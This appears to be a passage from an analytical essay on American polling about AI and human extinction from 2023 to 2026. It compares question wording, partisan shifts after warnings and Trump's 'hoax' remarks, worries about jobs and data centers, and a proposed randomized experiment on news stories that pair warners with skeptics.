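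The 14-point jump in the first row is the best evidence that something in early 2023 changed people's minds. Between the two polls, millions of people tried ChatGPT, OpenAI released GPT-4, thousands of people signed a letter asking for a pause, Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. Because the survey question was only about daily life, we can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT itself. The jump does show that opinion can move quickly, which is evidence against the idea that people's views of AI are too settled for news to affect them.

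Most of the net change came from the share of people who were equally concerned and excited, which fell from 46% to 36%. The share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%. If paired stories had left the public torn between two experts, the equally concerned and excited group might have grown. Its decline is evidence against a large effect of pairing, but the evidence is weak because stories about extinction were a small part of AI news and the question was not about extinction.

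Concern then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. If AI capability alone drove concern, it should have kept rising, because AI systems became far more capable over that time. Interest in extinction faded and later returned, so concern should also have dipped if warnings were driving it. People may have formed a general opinion of AI in 2023 and kept it.

Worry about the end of humanity, by contrast, was lower in March 2025 than in November 2023, although AI had improved a great deal, and returned to its earlier level by June. The rise from 37% in March to 43% in June is only just larger than chance might explain. YouGov's June poll had a margin of error of about four points, and if the March poll had the same, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly six points. The November 2023 figure may also have been unusually high, since YouGov asked the question three days after OpenAI's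 board fired Sam Altman, when AI was getting heavy news coverage.

The last row shows a clearer increase. The share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose by 13 points in six months, then stayed about the same until spring 2026. Extinction risk was not a top news story in early 2025, but the rise may still reflect other AI coverage. The large content studies stop in October 2024, so researchers cannot check whether the news became more negative at the same time.

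### Why one poll found 27% and another 73%

Pollsters have also asked about human survival, but their polls do not form a series. YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll for the magazine The Argument that put a similar question to registered voters. Public First polled adults online for Politico just after Coxon's post, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of the month.

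| Poll | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, in SmarterArticles | Oct. 23–27, 2025 | 1,770 adults | 53%: somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity |
| The Argument, in Jain | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27%: likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | Sept. 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | 63%: at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity |
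| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published Sept. 30, 2026 | Adults | 73%: very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |

Much of the apparent trend in the last column, where fear of AI halves by June and then nearly triples, comes from differences in question wording. Saying that extinction is likely is a much stronger claim than saying you are concerned that AI could potentially threaten survival. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could answer no to the first question and "very concerned" to the second. "Destroy humanity" is also vaguer than "go extinct", since some people may take it to mean the ruin of human culture or character.

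YouGov's long-running question is similarly ambiguous. Someone asked how concerned they are about a possibility might report how bad it would be, how likely they think it is, or both. A change in the answers is still informative as long as the wording stays the same, but the level of concern is not an estimate of how many people expect to die.

News reports on the September polls sometimes left out these distinctions. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes Politico's result in its headline, but 26 of the 63 points came from people who called the risk moderate. Only 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, and another 20% called the risk significant. 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Landymore also concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", but a single poll cannot show that the leaders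 persuaded anyone. Almost a year before Coxon resigned, more than half of Americans had already told Yahoo's pollsters that AI was likely to destroy humanity.

Answers to policy questions depend just as much on the choices offered. When Politico's pollsters offered a pause or continued development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac's pollsters offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

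### What changed after Coxon's post

The best evidence would be a question about extinction that the same pollster asked in August 2026 and again in late September. The closest substitute is a Quinnipiac University Poll question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good. These figures had changed little since March, despite the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's post and alarming television news in between.

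That result makes it unlikely that the warnings turned large numbers of people against AI in general. It also fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which extinction headlines had little consistent effect on how people rated more ordinary harms. The warnings could still have changed beliefs about extinction, which can change without affecting what people expect from a chatbot at work.

The public's fears also differed from the warners' main concern. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. If people had simply adopted the concerns raised in September, the second group should have been larger, since Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Amodei were mostly worried about AI escaping control.

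Many people thought the warners were sincere but didn't trust them much. About half of respondents to a Politico poll thought AI leaders who warned of extinction meant what they said, while 26% thought it was marketing. But 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Their warnings might still persuade listeners, who could reason that an executive would not criticize his own product without cause. Or listeners might believe the danger but reject the executive's proposed solution. The polls do not connect the answers about sincerity and trust, so they can't show which reaction is more common.

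Britain offers another comparison because the same warnings reached people there, but American party politics mattered less. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after that week's warnings. The warnings may have contributed to the rise, but it could also have been part of a longer, unrelated trend.

Coverage can change how important people think a subject is without changing their opinion of it. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not put it in their top two. September's coverage therefore had far more room to raise the priority voters gave AI than to raise the number who had heard that it might be dangerous. Asking the same question again would show whether that priority rose.

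No poll from November or early December 2026 appears to have repeated any of the extinction questions, so it is unknown whether September's level of worry lasted. Earlier results are mixed. General concern about AI never fell back after 2023, but worry about the end of humanity did fall for a time.

### How liberals and conservatives moved apart

The largest change on any extinction question was among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. In September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

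The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be due to chance. Even if each poll had included only about 300 liberals, chance could have produced a change of up to about 11 points after allowing for weighting. However, pollsters interviewed different people each time, and someone who called themselves moderate in 2023 may call themselves liberal now. Some of the rise could therefore come from worried people joining the group instead of liberals becoming worried.

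An obvious explanation is a party cue, a signal from a political leader that supporters use to form an opinion. President Trump called the danger a "hoax" on September 14, 2026, which might have made his supporters less worried. The polls below show the political gap at different times, but their questions differ, so only the direction of each gap can be compared.

| Date | Question | Left | Right |
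|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% |
| Feb.–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% |
| Sept. 13–15, 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% |
| September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% |
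| Sept. 18–21, 2026 | AI risks are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% |

The second row comes from a YouGov survey about technology in general. The last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist.

Trump's posts cannot have started the divergence. About six months before them, Democrats were already more worried than Republicans about a technology ending humanity, though that question did not single out AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the parties had switched places on confidence in AI since late 2024. The survey of 5,154 adults ran from July 5 to August 1, 2026, more than a month before the posts. Its sample of online volunteers may not represent the country perfectly, but this could explain the switch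 only if the same method had produced different errors in different years.

Almost all of the gap opened because liberals became more worried. Conservatives did not become noticeably less worried, although a "hoax" cue would be expected to have that effect. Trump may also have contributed to the rise among liberals, since people sometimes adopt a view because a politician they dislike rejects it. His administration had backed the AI industry well before September, which could also have led liberals to distrust the technology. Conservatives might also have become as worried as liberals if their own leaders had warned about AI. Comparing 2023 with September 2026 cannot separate these possibilities or show when liberals became more worried.

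Politico's poll could help show whether Trump's posts influenced his voters, because it ran from the day before the posts to the day after. The pollsters could compare the Trump voters they interviewed on Sunday, September 13, with those they interviewed on Tuesday, September 15. If there were about 230 on each day, they could reliably detect only a difference of about nine points or more. People who answer an online survey on its first day may also differ from later respondents, and some of Tuesday's respondents would not have heard about the posts. But the comparison would still be better evidence about Trump's influence than any of the published ones.

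Party has a smaller effect than it may seem. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk in a poll taken largely during and after his posts, and Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. They differed more over a pause, which 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters favored. Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its measure combined worries about many subjects, from discrimination to the suffering of AI systems, so it could have missed a partisan gap on extinction alone.

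### Jobs, data centers and daily use

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI and employment. In Pew Research Center's polls, the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a rise from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 on a similar question. In the May poll reported in CBS News (2026), most Americans also expected job losses.

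Workers have not become more worried about their own jobs, however. According to YouGov, 35% of American workers were concerned in July 2023 that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours. The figure was 35% again in June 2025 and 36% in the April 2026 poll. If workers were learning about the danger mainly from their own workplaces, the personal and national figures should have risen together. The difference suggests that they form their view of the national job market from news reports and other people's stories. This is some of the better evidence that coverage of AI in general affects opinion, though it concerns jobs rather than extinction.

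Job fears could still explain why some groups have become more negative. In surveys by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University, the share of adults under 30 who said AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also connects young people's growing concern with the fear of losing work. Young adults are more likely than older ones to be liberal, so job fears may account for part of the shift among liberals. But someone can fear unemployment without fearing extinction, and nobody has checked whether the same people became worried about both.

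Local disputes over data centers gave people another reason to dislike AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February and March 2026, as these disputes were growing. Only 17% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade, 42% expected a negative one, and majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Higher electricity bills may make people more likely to agree with any criticism of AI in a poll, including the claim that it will kill everyone, for which the bills are not evidence. Pollsters could test this by comparing extinction worries in counties with and without a proposed data center, before and after the proposal.

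Polls show that many frequent AI users worry about extinction, but many also expect AI to benefit society. In a YouGov survey about possible causes of human extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Yet in June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected AI to have a positive impact on society and 27% expected a negative one. Using AI may convince people that it is powerful, which makes both great benefits and disaster easier to imagine. Or people who already find AI fascinating may both use it and think about its dangers.

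AI use does not easily explain the political gap. YouGov (2026) found in March that 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones. If regular use made people fear extinction, conservatives should have been more worried than liberals. Use also doesn't necessarily make people better judges. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers behind the Rutgers survey, said AI use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge".

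### Coverage, warnings and pairing

Critics of false balance often treat three possible effects as one. News about AI in general may make people more or less worried. A warning may raise worry among those who hear it. Placing a skeptic beside the warner may change how people interpret the warning, including how divided they think experts are. A critic who blames pairing the two for public fear or complacency needs evidence of the third effect.

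Polls provide some evidence that general coverage affects opinion, because opinion jumped in 2023 and because people became more worried about jobs nationally but not about their own. They provide less evidence about the effect of warnings. To measure that, pollsters would have to ask the same question about extinction shortly before and after a burst of news, and ask respondents what they had seen. Even then, greater worry among those who saw the news would not prove that the news caused it, because worried people may pay more attention to alarming news. Interviewing the same people each time would help by showing whose opinion had changed.

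The published polls cannot show whether pairing warners with skeptics changed public opinion, because they don't separate people who saw paired stories from people who saw warnings alone. Nobody has counted how many warners appeared with a skeptic. In September 2026, PBS aired a warning without a skeptic, and ABC aired one alongside Trump's denial. Comparing the two audiences would not isolate the effect of pairing, because viewers chose their channels and the audiences probably differed before the broadcasts.

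To isolate pairing, researchers would have to decide at random who sees what. They could recruit people to receive a short news email every day for a month and divide them into four groups. One group's emails would include warnings about extinction, another's would include skeptics' arguments, a third's would include both, and the last group's would include neither. The effect of pairing itself is whatever remains after subtracting the separate effects of the two voices:

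pairing effect = both − warner only − skeptic only + neither

Suppose that at the end of the month, 40% of people who saw neither voice were worried about extinction, compared with 50% of those who saw only warners and 35% of those who saw only skeptics. The warners raised worry by ten points and the skeptics lowered it by five, so if the two effects add up, 45% of the group that saw both should be worried. If only 41% were, showing the two together would have lowered worry by a further four points. If 45% were, showing them together would have had no additional effect, even though the skeptics had offset half the effect of the warnings.

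Researchers should also ask participants what share of AI researchers they think accept each side's claim, since false balance could distort that estimate without changing how worried participants are. A fifth group could receive both voices and the results of a survey of AI researchers, to test whether weight-of-evidence reporting corrects the estimate. Asking everyone again a month after the last email would show whether any effect lasted.

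Such an experiment would be expensive because it would need a large sample. The pairing effect combines four measurements, each with its own random error, so detecting a five-point effect on the share of worried people would take about 3,100 participants per group, or 12,500 in the first four groups. Detecting a two-point effect would take more than 78,000. The September 2026 polls each had a few thousand respondents at most, so even with the right questions and a randomly divided sample, they could have missed a real effect of pairing.

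The change since September would be much cheaper to measure. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked representative samples the same core questions about AI in February–March and June–July 2026, and published the answers by party, age and use of AI. A third survey asking the same questions would show which groups had changed their minds since the summer, but not whether Coxon, Trump or their neighbors had influenced them.
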